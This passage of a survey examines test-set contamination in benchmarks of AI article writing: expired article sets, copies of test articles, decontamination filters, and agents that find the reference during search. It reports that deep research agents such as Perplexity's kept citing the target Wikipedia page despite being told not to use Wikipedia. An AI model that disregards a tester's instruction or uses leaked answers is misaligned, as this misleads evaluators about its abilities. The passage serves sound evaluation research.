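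Kaffee and Johnson cite FreshWiki as an example of the first proposal, but they mistakenly write that Shao and colleagues created a model and so could make sure that no test data was in its training data. Shao and colleagues ran STORM on OpenAI's models, whose training data they did not control. FreshWiki is therefore an example of the situation Kaffee and Johnson warn about, in which testers of a closed model have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date.

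The five-month gap between GPT-4's stated cutoff and FreshWiki's first list of pages is in line with the buffer that Paleka and colleagues discuss. It doesn't meet the stricter rule, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and at most six of the 20 monthly lists are from after that.

For the second proposal, Kaffee and Johnson point to existing work on contradictions within Wikipedia and on the positions editors take when they debate whether to delete an article. A tester could show a model such a debate without its outcome, ask what the editors should do, and compare the answer with what they decided. Editors produce this material in their normal work, so it takes them no extra time. Kaffee and Johnson are wary of asking editors to do more, because it would take them away from writing the encyclopedia.

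They consider editors' discussions safer than articles because developers typically don't train on the discussions. They give no measurements for this, and web crawlers can collect the discussions because they are public pages, so a tester would still need to choose discussions from after the cutoff. Predicting an editorial decision also takes a different skill from writing an article. A model might recognise a badly sourced page and still be unable to find good sources for an article it writes.

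## Copies of test articles and the reuse of old article sets

An article that is new to one model usually ends up in the training data of later ones. Shao and colleagues included Wikipedia's page on LK-99, the supposed superconductor, in FreshWiki. Editors wrote the page in the summer of 2023, so GPT-4 had no earlier version to learn from, but a model whose training data runs to 2024 or later may have been trained on several copies of it. Researchers still test newer models on FreshWiki, although the dates of its articles no longer ensure that they are new to the model.

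### How an article reaches later models

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy, change and republish its articles, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and keep the same licence. Wikipedia's own dumps have included the LK-99 page since 2023. Other copies have followed:

- Stanford OVAL distributes the plain text of FreshWiki's articles on Hugging Face, the company's website for sharing models and data.
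- Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, released a full Wikipedia dump from August 2024 together with a newer test set.
- Kiwix, a project that packages Wikipedia for offline reading, has an archive from August 2025. The researchers behind *PIXELRAG* (2026), a system that searches pictures of web pages, turned all 7,134,778 articles in it into screenshots.
- A snapshot from May 2026 puts 7.6 million English articles on Hugging Face, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*.

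Mirrors, translations and rewritten versions create more copies of test articles. The snapshot from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service, includes the dates when editors created each article and last changed it. But most people who build a corpus from the ordinary dumps keep only the plain text and lose the revision dates, so a developer can't later use them to exclude everything newer than a certain month.

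Developers can try to keep a test article out of the training data with three kinds of filter. An address filter drops pages from listed websites. Exact matching drops documents that share a long unbroken run of words with the article. Near-duplicate matching drops documents that share most of their short word sequences with the article, so it can catch lightly edited copies. The table gives the expected result for each route.

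| Route | Address filter | Exact matching | Near-duplicate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own page | Catches it | Catches it if the wording is unchanged | Catches it |
| Dump or packaged snapshot | Works only if the file keeps each article's address | Catches it if the wording is unchanged | Catches it |
| Mirror | Misses it unless someone has listed the site | Catches most, but a changed footnote number can break the match | Catches most |
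| Translation | Catches Wikipedia's other language editions if it blocks the whole domain | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rewritten version | Misses it unless someone has listed the site | Catches only passages copied word for word | Catches only light rewriting |
| The test set's public release | Misses it unless someone has listed the download page | Catches it | Catches it |

The table applies to filters that compare text with the version of the article in the test set. Editors may have rewritten much of the page since that version was saved, so exact matching can miss a newer copy that repeats most of the same facts. None of the text filters can detect an article's text in a screenshot.

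Developers also produce rewritten and translated copies themselves. In November 2026, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents their training data, which includes Wikipedia and about 5.6 trillion tokens kept from two public web collections. About three quarters of that web text is synthetic, made by programs that rephrased web pages, translated them into English or turned them into questions and answers. The team also had a language model write 1.1 billion training texts, such as lesson plans and documentary scripts, each based on documents retrieved from the team's own web data. If one of those documents was a copy of a test article, the new text may contain its facts in entirely different words.

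### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, its machine-written encyclopedia, on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. More than half of them carry a notice that xAI adapted them from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared almost the whole site with Wikipedia:

1. They downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles between 28 and 30 October and paired them by title with the articles in Wikipedia's dump of 28 October.
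2. They cut every article into chunks of 250 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100.
3. They compared the meaning of the chunks by cosine similarity, as FreshWiki's soft recall does for headings, and matched chunks with their closest counterparts in the paired article.
4. They averaged the similarities for each article and each group of articles.

| Grokipedia articles | Mean similarity to Wikipedia |
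|---|---|
| With the notice that xAI adapted them from Wikipedia (56%) | 0.90 |
| Without the notice | 0.77 |
| On topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial | 0.73 |
| On all other topics | 0.82 |

A similarity of 0.90 means that two passages are close in meaning, not that 90% of their words are the same. Two people who write independently about the same power station will also produce passages that are close in meaning, and Triedman and Mantzarlis give no figure for such a pair. On Saeed and Razniewski's measure, which compares words, Grokipedia scored below 0.5. The best evidence of copying comes from individual passages. Both encyclopedias make the same grammatical mistake in describing the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India as "Commissioned on 1996", and the Grokipedia article carries no notice that it comes from Wikipedia.

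The pages most similar to Wikipedia's were those that its quality scale rates as stub, start or C-class. xAI's system had rewritten "Good" and "Featured" articles much more heavily. It had mostly adapted pages on sport, media and technology, but rewritten those on politics, history and people. Within an article, the introduction was closest to Wikipedia, and similarity fell steadily towards the end.

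This pattern matters because article sets usually select good pages. FreshWiki takes only articles rated B-class or better, so Grokipedia's versions of them are probably among the more heavily rewritten, which text matching is least likely to catch. Most FreshWiki subjects are probably on Grokipedia. It launched with only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia pages on the same subjects received 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that month. A test set of new pages without a quality filter would have the opposite problem, because Grokipedia's versions of short, weak pages are close to copies and text matching would find many of them.

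Rewriting changes the wording but can keep the names, so a model that has read the Grokipedia article could score well on entity recall without having seen the Wikipedia page. The rewritten articles are also long. Measured by outline size, the median article without the notice is 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart. It therefore has room for most of the original facts, though it may still leave some out.

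Blocking Grokipedia's address would not be enough to keep its articles out of training data, because Triedman and Mantzarlis published nearly the whole site on Hugging Face for other researchers to study. Outside testers usually can't know whether a particular model was trained on the site or this copy, so they should assume that any web crawl from November 2025 onwards may contain rewritten copies of articles from 2022 to 2024.

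### FreshWiki three years later

*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) used all 100 FreshWiki test topics to evaluate a system built on STORM, with Llama 3.1 70B as the model. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers all sizes of the model and gives December 2023 as the cutoff for pretraining data. FreshWiki's monthly lists run from February 2022 to September 2023, so they are all between three and 22 months older than that cutoff, although they were all from after the original GPT-4's cutoff.

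Llama 3.1's training data could have included the pages from a dump, a web crawl or a mirror. FreshWiki's release is a less likely source, since Shao and colleagues' paper only appeared in February 2024. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version fits the Wikipedia of May 2019 best, which suggests that its training data contained many more copies of old text than of new text. It may have memorized a page like LK-99 only weakly, but a tester can no longer rule out memorization from the dates alone.

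FrankenReport shows how expiry affects one kind of comparison. The system saves time by stopping work on a section once more research seems unlikely to improve it. It can produce three drafts:

- *Sketch* comes from the model's own knowledge, guided by short summaries of the planned sections, which the system bases on one initial search.
- *Verify* adds one round of searching for each section.
- *Expand* runs STORM's full research process.

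Average factual accuracy across sections, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for Sketch, 0.62 for Verify and 0.75 for Expand. If Llama 3.1 has memorized the FreshWiki articles, its Sketch drafts on those topics are better than they would be on new topics, so searching adds less. The comparison would then understate the benefit of research, so the finding that research improves accuracy still holds.

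FreshWiki also supplied only 1,686 of the 17,106 sections, or about 10%, and half of the topics came from a collection of subjects without Wikipedia pages. If memory raised Sketch's accuracy on the FreshWiki sections by as much as 0.10, the overall average would rise by only 0.01, compared with the gain of 0.15 from full research. Memory may have a larger effect on the part of the system that predicts when to stop. Jiang and colleagues trained it on examples from all the topic collections, including FreshWiki, and training on remembered topics could make it stop too early on new ones.

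### Absolute scores and comparisons

An absolute score on an expired article set is a poor measure of a system's research or writing. An entity recall of 20% might mean that the system found a fifth of the names through research, or that it found a tenth and remembered another tenth from training. Comparisons between two methods on the same model can be more reliable.

Let $s$ be the share of the reference article's names that a method finds by searching, and $m$ the share that it supplies from the model's memory. Suppose that the two are independent and that the article includes every name from either source. Then

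$$\text{entity recall} = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - m)$$

If methods A and B make equal use of memory, the difference between them is

$$(s_A - s_B)(1 - m)$$

This has the same sign as $s_A - s_B$, so the better researcher still ranks first, but its lead shrinks. Suppose A finds 20% of the names, B finds 16%, and memory supplies 25% of the names each one misses. They score 40% and 37%, so A's lead drops from 4 points to 3. On a small test set, that may make a real difference statistically insignificant.

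The ranking is less safe if the methods use memory differently. If A writes only from its sources and B also writes what it remembers, B catches up when

$$1 - 0.84(1 - m) = 0.20, \qquad m \approx 0.048$$

The system that researches worse can match the better one by recalling only about 5% of the names from memory. An expired set is therefore a poor choice for comparing different models, or for comparing a method that starts from memory with one that starts from a search. It can still be used to compare two ways of organising the same search results, if both let the model add facts equally freely.

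Published comparisons on FreshWiki also disagree for reasons that probably have little to do with memory. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* compares three methods on FreshWiki, including STORM and outline-driven RAG, which it calls RAG. The table shows its results beside those of Shao and colleagues and those that Gu and colleagues got with GPT-4o on their newer test set.

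| Test | Articles | Outline-driven RAG: ROUGE-1 / entity recall | STORM: ROUGE-1 / entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | FreshWiki | 44.26 / 12.57 | 45.82 / 14.10 |
| *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* | FreshWiki | 47.43 / 16.18 | 43.51 / 13.37 |
| Gu and colleagues | FreshWiki-2024 | 31.01 / 7.85 | 40.56 / 12.19 |

STORM leads by 1.5 points of entity recall in the first test, trails by 2.8 in the second and leads by 4.3 in the third. The first two tests both use FreshWiki, so the choice of articles can't explain why the order changed between them. Differences in what the models memorised might contribute, but the search engine, the instructions and the details of each RAG version seem more likely causes. Anyone who reuses an old set should therefore rerun the competing methods instead of copying their published scores, even if memorisation isn't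 a concern.

### Building a new set every year

Testers can replace an article set once it becomes too old. Gu and colleagues built FreshWiki-2024 by repeating FreshWiki's procedure with the most edited pages of each month of 2024 and choosing 100 articles at random. They say it contains only entries "revised during 2024" and argue that all the test material is therefore newer than the usual training cutoffs.

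The new set repeats FreshWiki's problem with pages like Lahaina, because a revision in 2024 doesn't make an article's facts new. The paper's sample article, for example, is about AlphaFold. DeepMind released the third version of this protein-folding program in 2024, but the article's outline also covers the first two versions and competitions going back to CASP12 in 2016. Other topics are new, such as *Vultures 1*, an album from 2024. When given this topic, STORM produced material about the birds. Gu and colleagues attribute the mistake to STORM planning its research without checking the topic first. It also suggests that the model had no useful memory of the album's page.

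The models were too recent to rule out that they had trained on some of the test articles. The researchers used the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the 19 September 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and DeepSeek-V3. Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on release dates when the cutoff is unclear. A tester who did so could use only the December list for this version of GPT-4o and only the last three lists for this version of Qwen-Max.

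New sets also make it hard to measure progress from one year to the next. STORM's entity recall was 14.10% with GPT-4 on FreshWiki and 12.19% with GPT-4o on FreshWiki-2024. GPT-4o may have remembered less, but the two sets also differ in difficulty. Shao and colleagues excluded articles over 3,000 words from FreshWiki, while Gu and colleagues set no such limit for FreshWiki-2024 and deliberately kept some articles over 15,000 tokens. Longer articles name more people and places, so a generated article of a given length covers a smaller share of them.

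A tester could make scores from different years comparable by running one unchanged model on every year's article set. Llama 3.1 would suit this because anyone can keep a copy of its weights, and its pretraining data ends in December 2023, so articles about events of 2025 and 2026 are equally new to it. If its score fell by 3 points from one year's set to the next, the second set would probably be about 3 points harder, and the tester could allow for that when comparing newer models. The search results would still change over time unless the tester saved them too.

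Sets of test articles are usually easy to renew because Wikipedia's editors have already written the reference texts. For other tasks, getting new reference texts can be the main obstacle. *FreshTab* (2025) describes a program that collects recent Wikipedia tables to test how well models describe data. The new tables have no written descriptions to compare with the models' output, so *FreshTab* relies on human judgement and on scores that don't need a reference text.

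*Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* also offers an alternative to recent articles. Its WikiStart set has 1,246 short pages that Wikipedia's editors have flagged for expansion. The researchers argue that leakage is less likely because the information is scattered across websites that rarely cite the Wikipedia article. That makes the research more realistic, but it doesn't stop a model from memorising the page, and Grokipedia copies short pages most closely. The references in the WikiStart test sample average only 249 words, compared with about 2,430 in the researchers' FreshWiki sample. STORM's ROUGE-1 score rises from 43.51 on FreshWiki to 59.36 on WikiStart, probably because a long generated article easily covers the words of a very short reference. So a WikiStart score is weak evidence of how well a system would do on a full-length article.

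### Removing test text from training data

Developers can also delete test material before training. *K2-Horizon* gives an unusually detailed account of how this works:

1. The team split each test item into a question, an answer and, where there was one, an accompanying passage.
2. Software looked for any sequence of 8 tokens from the item in the training documents and extended each match as far as it went.
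3. It scored the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
4. The team deleted every document with a score of at least 0.85, rather than only the matching passage.

The method removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. The team had also found matches in 8,462 documents from two other datasets but had not finished removing them. About 87% of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were almost exact copies. The method is designed to find such copies, so these scores don't indicate how many reworded copies remain. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Their own training data contains a great deal of both.

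The team also limited the cleaning to tests it wanted to report. It searched for material from 208 benchmarks but deleted matches for only 18, none of which is an article-writing test. A developer who doesn't plan to publish a FreshWiki score has little reason to remove FreshWiki's articles.

A developer who wanted to remove the 100 test articles would lose very little data, because they are a tiny part of Wikipedia, but finding the copies would be harder. A title is often shorter than 8 tokens, so the search would have to use the full reference article. It would probably catch mirrors and FreshWiki's release. But a web page that reprints two paragraphs of a 2,000-word article would probably score well below 0.85, and Grokipedia's rewritten version might too. News reports of the same events would stay in the data, as they should if the test is meant to allow ordinary background knowledge.

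Removing copies of test articles from the training data therefore helps against word-for-word recall, but much less against remembered facts, which matter more for entity recall. Outside testers must also trust the developer's word that the copies were removed, unless the training data is public. The K2 team released most of its data, so a tester could search it for a particular article, but testers can't do this for the leading closed models.

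### Keeping the list private

A tester could instead keep the list of articles secret. This would prevent developers from training a model specifically for those topics or accidentally training on a published copy of the test set. However, the articles would still be on Wikipedia and in its dumps, so a secret set would expire almost as fast as a public one.

The choice of test articles is also hard to keep secret. If the tester publishes FreshWiki's selection rule, anyone can rebuild the pool of candidates from Wikipedia's public rankings, and only the final random choice stays hidden. Testing a closed model means sending its developer every title, so the tester would need an agreement that the developer won't keep or use them.

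The main drawback of keeping the article set private is that nobody else can check it. Outsiders could not see how many pages resemble the Lahaina page, look for machine-written references or rerun the test with another method. Developers willing to remove the articles from their training data would not know which ones they were.

Delaying the list's release would avoid part of this drawback. Before the test, the tester could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that reveals nothing about the titles but changes if anyone alters them. The tester would then release the list with the results, or at the latest when new models' cutoffs pass the date of the articles. By then the list would no longer need to be secret, and others could check it against the hash to confirm that the tester had not swapped out inconvenient topics.

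## Wiki Live Challenge and agents that can look up the article

A system can open a test article during the test even if a fresh or secret article set has kept that article out of the model's training data. This problem has grown as testers have moved from systems with fixed steps, like STORM, to *deep research agents*, in which a language model searches the web, reads pages, decides what to look up next and writes a report with citations. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eleven such agents write articles on subjects that Wikipedia had only recently covered. Several cited the same pages that the researchers were using as reference articles.

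*Search-time contamination* occurs when a system finds the test answer or its source online during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Search-Time Data Contamination* for web content that derives from the test set. For article writing, the term must also include the source, because the Wikipedia page exists before anyone uses it in a test.

### One hundred new Good Articles

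Wang and colleagues started with the Wikipedia articles created between 1 March and 1 December 2025. Only 304 had passed Wikipedia's Good Article review, which checks a page against six criteria, including neutrality, breadth and sourcing. The researchers ranked these articles by number of sources and depth of structure, left out lists, and selected 100. Their creation-date rule is stricter than FreshWiki's, which accepts old pages with many recent edits.

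It still lets in old subjects. One of the articles is "Parasitic ant", and biologists were writing about such ants long before 2025.

The writing score, one of the benchmark's two main scores, uses 39 criteria from Wikipedia's own guidelines: 21 on prose and introductions, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the agent's article with the Wikipedia article and has to pick a winner on each criterion, with no ties. The score is the percentage of criteria that the agent's article wins, so 50 means parity with Wikipedia.

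The coverage score measures how many of the reference article's facts the agent found. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, splits the reference article into a list of facts $F$ and the generated article $G$ into statements. For each fact $f$, software picks the ten most relevant statements in $G$, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checks them against the fact. $\text{Fact}(f, G)$ is 1 if they agree with it and 0 if they contradict it or don't mention it. Then

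$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \text{Fact}(f, G)$$

An article that supports 45 of 150 facts has 30% coverage. Like entity recall, coverage doesn't penalise extra material, but it compares whole facts rather than names.

The table shows both scores, averaged over the 100 articles, and the share of each agent's statements that cite the target page. LangChain is an open framework that can run on different models.

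| Agent | Writing | Coverage (%) | Statements citing the target page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.38 | 29.21 | 33.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.33 | 28.83 | 23.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.18 | 30.76 | 14.74 |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25.15 | 22.22 | 4.67 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.67 | 7.08 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08 | 25.12 | 0.83 |
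| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.62 | 20.96 | 0.09 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 19.13 | 22.97 | 0.00 |
| Grok Deep Search | 28.38 | 20.73 | 0.00 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 15.05 | 22.73 | not reported |
| Deep Researcher | 2.28 | 5.62 | not reported |

On average, the best agent covered 30.76% of the facts in a reference article. On "Parasitic ant", every agent gave the general definitions, but none gave precise figures such as gene counts.

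Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are far behind human editors. The coverage scores support this better than the writing scores do, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred Gemini 3 Pro's text to Wikipedia's on most criteria. The judge may be biased towards its successor, but it also preferred GPT-5's text on most criteria. It agreed with human annotators on 83.59% of 390 judgements about ten pairs of articles.

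### Why a recent date doesn't help

The researchers saved the reference articles on 15 December 2025 and collected the agents' articles between then and 19 December. Every reference article was therefore on Wikipedia while the agents worked, and a search for the title would normally find it. Using recently created articles guards against memorisation, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the article during the test. It may even make the agent more likely to rely on the Wikipedia page, because few other websites will have a good summary of a new or obscure subject.

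The protection against memorisation doesn't last long either. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which wasn't among the models tested, has a stated cutoff of August 2025, so its training data could include articles from the first six months of the nine-month window. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff falls after the window ends.

Wang and colleagues knew that agents might open the target pages, so their prompt told the agents not to use Wikipedia. Some of the web services show the user a question before they start, and the testers repeated the instruction in their replies. Perplexity's agent still cited the target page for a third of its statements, and Gemini 3 Pro's agent did so for almost a quarter.

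The researchers treat these rates as a measure of how well each agent follows a prohibition. The search tool probably affects them too. LangChain had low rates with both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, and both versions used the Tavily search engine. If Tavily rarely returned the target page, the models had little opportunity to violate the prohibition.

### What the correction leaves in

Before calculating coverage, Wang and colleagues removed every statement that cited the target page. Perplexity's 29.21% therefore comes from the remaining two thirds of its statements. But the correction relies on the agents' own citations, so it misses leaks of at least three kinds:

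- Text from a mirror or from Grokipedia passes because the citation gives a different address.
- An agent can read a fact on the target page, follow the footnote and cite the newspaper it leads to.
- An agent can use the page without citing anything. When Gemini 2.5 Flash splits up an article, its instructions are to give an uncited statement the next citation in the text, so a sentence copied from Wikipedia can end up credited to a newspaper.

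Of the ways an agent can use the existing article, following its footnotes is probably the hardest to detect. The footnotes of a Good Article list sources that editors have already found. An agent that works through them will write an accurate article with proper citations, but the editors will have done much of its research.

The correction can also be too harsh, because an agent loses credit for real research if it found a fact in a news report but cited Wikipedia for convenience.

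The three agents with the highest leakage rates also have the three highest coverage scores, even after the correction. If leakage and coverage were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 84 times among the nine agents with published rates. Uncited use of the target page would explain it, but so would thorough searching, since an agent that opens more pages will find more facts and is also more likely to come across Wikipedia. Two of the three agents are Google products, so they are hardly independent. Rerunning the same agents with Wikipedia blocked would show which explanation is right.

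The paper describes no such correction for the writing score, so the judge presumably saw the whole article, including any passages based on the target page. Because the judge has to pick a winner, an exact copy of the reference article should score about 50, which would be a large gain for most of these agents. Perplexity's score of 27.38 suggests that it didn't copy on that scale, and Wang and colleagues reasonably point out that access to the page was not enough to produce a good article. An agent can score above 50 by taking the leaked page's facts and structure and improving on them, so Gemini 3 Pro's 58.33 is harder to interpret than GPT-5's 53.62.

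Doubao and Grok never cited a target page, but they may have read one. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find and organise research papers, uses published surveys as its reference and counts what agents retrieve instead of what they cite. In 504 runs, seven agents retrieved the source survey itself 119 times, including 77 times by Qwen, seven by Grok and five by Doubao. This shows that Grok and Doubao can reach the document a tester is using as the answer, but because the task was different, it doesn't show that they opened Wikipedia in Wang and colleagues' test. The weakest agents retrieved the survey most often, which is further evidence that finding the answer document doesn't guarantee a good result.

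### How much it raises scores

Nobody seems to have measured how much search-time contamination raises article-writing scores, but Han and colleagues have measured its effect on question answering. They tested three of Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test, with answers, on Hugging Face. Blocking that site cut accuracy on those questions by about 15%, which changes the score on the whole test by at most half a point.

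Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for copies anywhere on the web. They distinguish three levels of leakage on six sets of medical questions and detect each one differently:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include addresses that point to the test, such as a dataset page. Software compares the addresses with a list of patterns.
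- *Question-context leakage* means that a retrieved page contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. Software looks for the longest shared run of text, as in RETRO's overlap check.
- *Explicit answer leakage* means that the page contains both the question and the answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides. On one set, it found 83.3% of the cases that human annotators had marked and raised no false alarms.

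The table shows how often Tongyi Deep Research found an explicit answer, and how often its provisional answer was correct just before and just after it did. The researchers counted a step without an answer as wrong, which lowers the "before" figures.

| Question set | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
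| Medbullets | 3.0% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

Explicit answers clearly help the agent. Weaker levels of leakage had no consistent effect, and on MedQA the agent did slightly worse on questions with metadata leakage than on those without it.

Yongjie Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%) and on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.78%). The estimate is probably too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without those answers, that would explain only two percentage points. The rest could easily be because one group of questions was harder than the other.

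A high leakage rate doesn't always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score of 97% without search left little room for inflation, and it scored 99% with search. Article writing leaves much more room, since the best coverage in Wiki Live Challenge was about 31% and a single leaked page contains all the facts being scored.

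In the same study, Valyu Deep Research's leakage rate of zero on MedQA was also misleading. It apparently had no leaks because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, rather than the open web. On questions made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

### Agents that search to confirm what they know

Even if a tester removes every copy of the reference article, a model with search may still rely heavily on memory to score well. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the other models tested got roughly 20–25%.

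The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the search tool. In normal searches, more than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When models did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

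The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. The search records support this, but the experiment with missing documents is weaker evidence because the remaining documents included "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. An agent that trusted its sources could be misled by these, which is a different fault from relying too much on memory.

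The better evidence comes from their new test, 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. They excluded famous events, since models may learn about those quickly through later training. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, with an average drop of 29. Human searchers solved about the same share of both sets, 30% and 31%, so the new questions don't seem harder to research. The drop is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the models' existing knowledge had helped them search.

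This affects article writing whenever the subject is older than the page. An agent that already knows about parasitic ants knows which species, researchers and terms to search for. It will find good sources quickly and cite them, and no check for leaks will find anything wrong. Memory therefore supplies some facts directly and also makes the search more successful. The calculation for expired article sets assumed that memory and search contribute independently, so it can underestimate the benefit of memory.

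This matters to a tester who wants to know how the agent would handle a subject new to it, as LK-99 was to GPT-4, but not to someone who only wants a good article on ants.

### Blocking the article

The simplest way to keep the reference article out of a test is to block its address. FreshWiki blocked only the reference article, but a tester can block all of Wikipedia, Grokipedia and every known mirror. Blocking requires control of the search tool. Wiki Live Challenge ran six of its eleven agents through their ordinary web services and relied on instructions. Perplexity's API lets testers block websites, and Han and colleagues used it to block Hugging Face. They found fewer such controls in the APIs for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents in mid-2025.

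A list of blocked sites is never complete, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with several agents working together. An improved check found 11 questions that the system had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic added to its blocklist and reran those questions. The system still got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the questions was fairer than marking all 11 wrong, and the same approach would suit article writing. A tester who finds that an agent has read the reference article could block the source and have the agent write the article again, instead of deleting statements from the first version.

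Checking the text of each retrieved page catches copies at unknown addresses. Let $S(x)$ be the set of 13-word sequences in a text $x$. For a reference article $R$ and a retrieved page $D$, a simple measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S(R) \cap S(D)|}{|S(R)|}$$

A 2,000-word article contains 1,988 such sequences. An unchanged mirror would score 100%, and a page that reprints 200 words in one piece would score 9.5%. A newspaper report would score 0.7% if the article quoted 25 words from it. A threshold of around 3% would separate the copies from the newspaper report in this example, but a tester should set it using the article's real sources and some known mirrors.

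The software has to run this check before the agent sees any text from the page, including extracts in search results, which may already contain the article's opening sentences. Like the text filters for training data, the check would miss translations and thorough rewrites. Comparing meaning instead of wording would catch more of these, but it would also flag good sources, because they cover the same facts as the article.

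### Searching only older pages

Another option is to limit the search to pages from before the Wikipedia article existed, but search engines' date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested them on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

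Many of the leaks came from old pages that someone had updated. Others came from sidebars with links to current news, or from pages that displayed the wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Paleka and colleagues add that a search engine may favour old pages that later turned out to be important, because it ranks them with today's algorithm.

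These percentages don't apply directly to article writing. In a forecasting test, any later news about the outcome is a leak, but an article test only has to exclude copies and summaries of the reference article. A date filter would remove later news reports, which are legitimate sources. Editors kept working on many of the 2025 pages after creating them, so the reference articles may contain facts that no earlier source could supply. The filter would also let through older Wikipedia pages, even if an editor had since added a summary of the new article.

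*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines a date filter with a content filter. For the content filter, a language model is given each search result and the cutoff date, but not the forecasting question or its answer, and removes anything that mentions later events. Four forecasting models scored 12.65 to 16.35 points higher with the date filter alone than with both filters. Some of that difference comes from losing legitimate evidence, because the content filter kept only 40–43% of the results and also removed harmless mentions of scheduled events.

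An audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters found that 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the audit had cleared, so the true leak rate is unlikely to be above about 1.7%.

The rate per result is low, but research agents read many results. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 10 results would have a 13% chance of seeing at least one leak. An agent that read 100, about as many as STORM collects per article, would have a 75% chance. Real leaks probably cluster on certain topics, which would lower these figures. But in an article test, one leaked page may be a copy of the entire reference article.

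### Fixed document collections

A tester can avoid live search by giving every agent the same saved documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) did this for BrowseComp with documents that human annotators had checked. *CORE* (November 2026), a paper on search agents, uses that collection of 100,195 web documents and a snapshot of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. A dated snapshot would work well for testing article writing, because Wikipedia as it stood at the end of February 2025 contains plenty of background for the Wiki Live Challenge topics but none of the 100 articles.

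The tester would also need to save news reports, research papers and other sources, and could check them all for copies of the reference articles before the test. If the collection contained only the sources that Wikipedia's editors cited, it would show agents which sources the editors chose, so it should also include many relevant documents that the editors didn't cite. Searching this collection would be a narrower task than searching the whole web, but testers could repeat it exactly later.

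Of these methods, a fixed collection gives the best control over what an agent can read, but it only works for agents that let the tester replace the search tool. LangChain's framework allows this, and so do models run through an API. Finished products such as Perplexity Deep Research come with their own search, so the tester has to rely on whatever blocking the company offers and on records of the pages the agent opened. Yongjie Wang and colleagues report that commercial agents generally show only their final text and a list of URLs, so a tester can't see every search or what the agent read in the results.

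## Measuring what memory adds on fact-checks from late 2025

None of the tests built on FreshWiki, WikiGenBench or Wiki Live Challenge measures how much memory would have helped on comparable older articles, so the benefit of using new articles remains an assumption. The closest direct measurement comes from automated fact-checking, in which a system receives a claim, searches for evidence and gives a verdict. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues collected 901 claims published between October and December 2025 and estimated how many of these claims six language models could check from memory.

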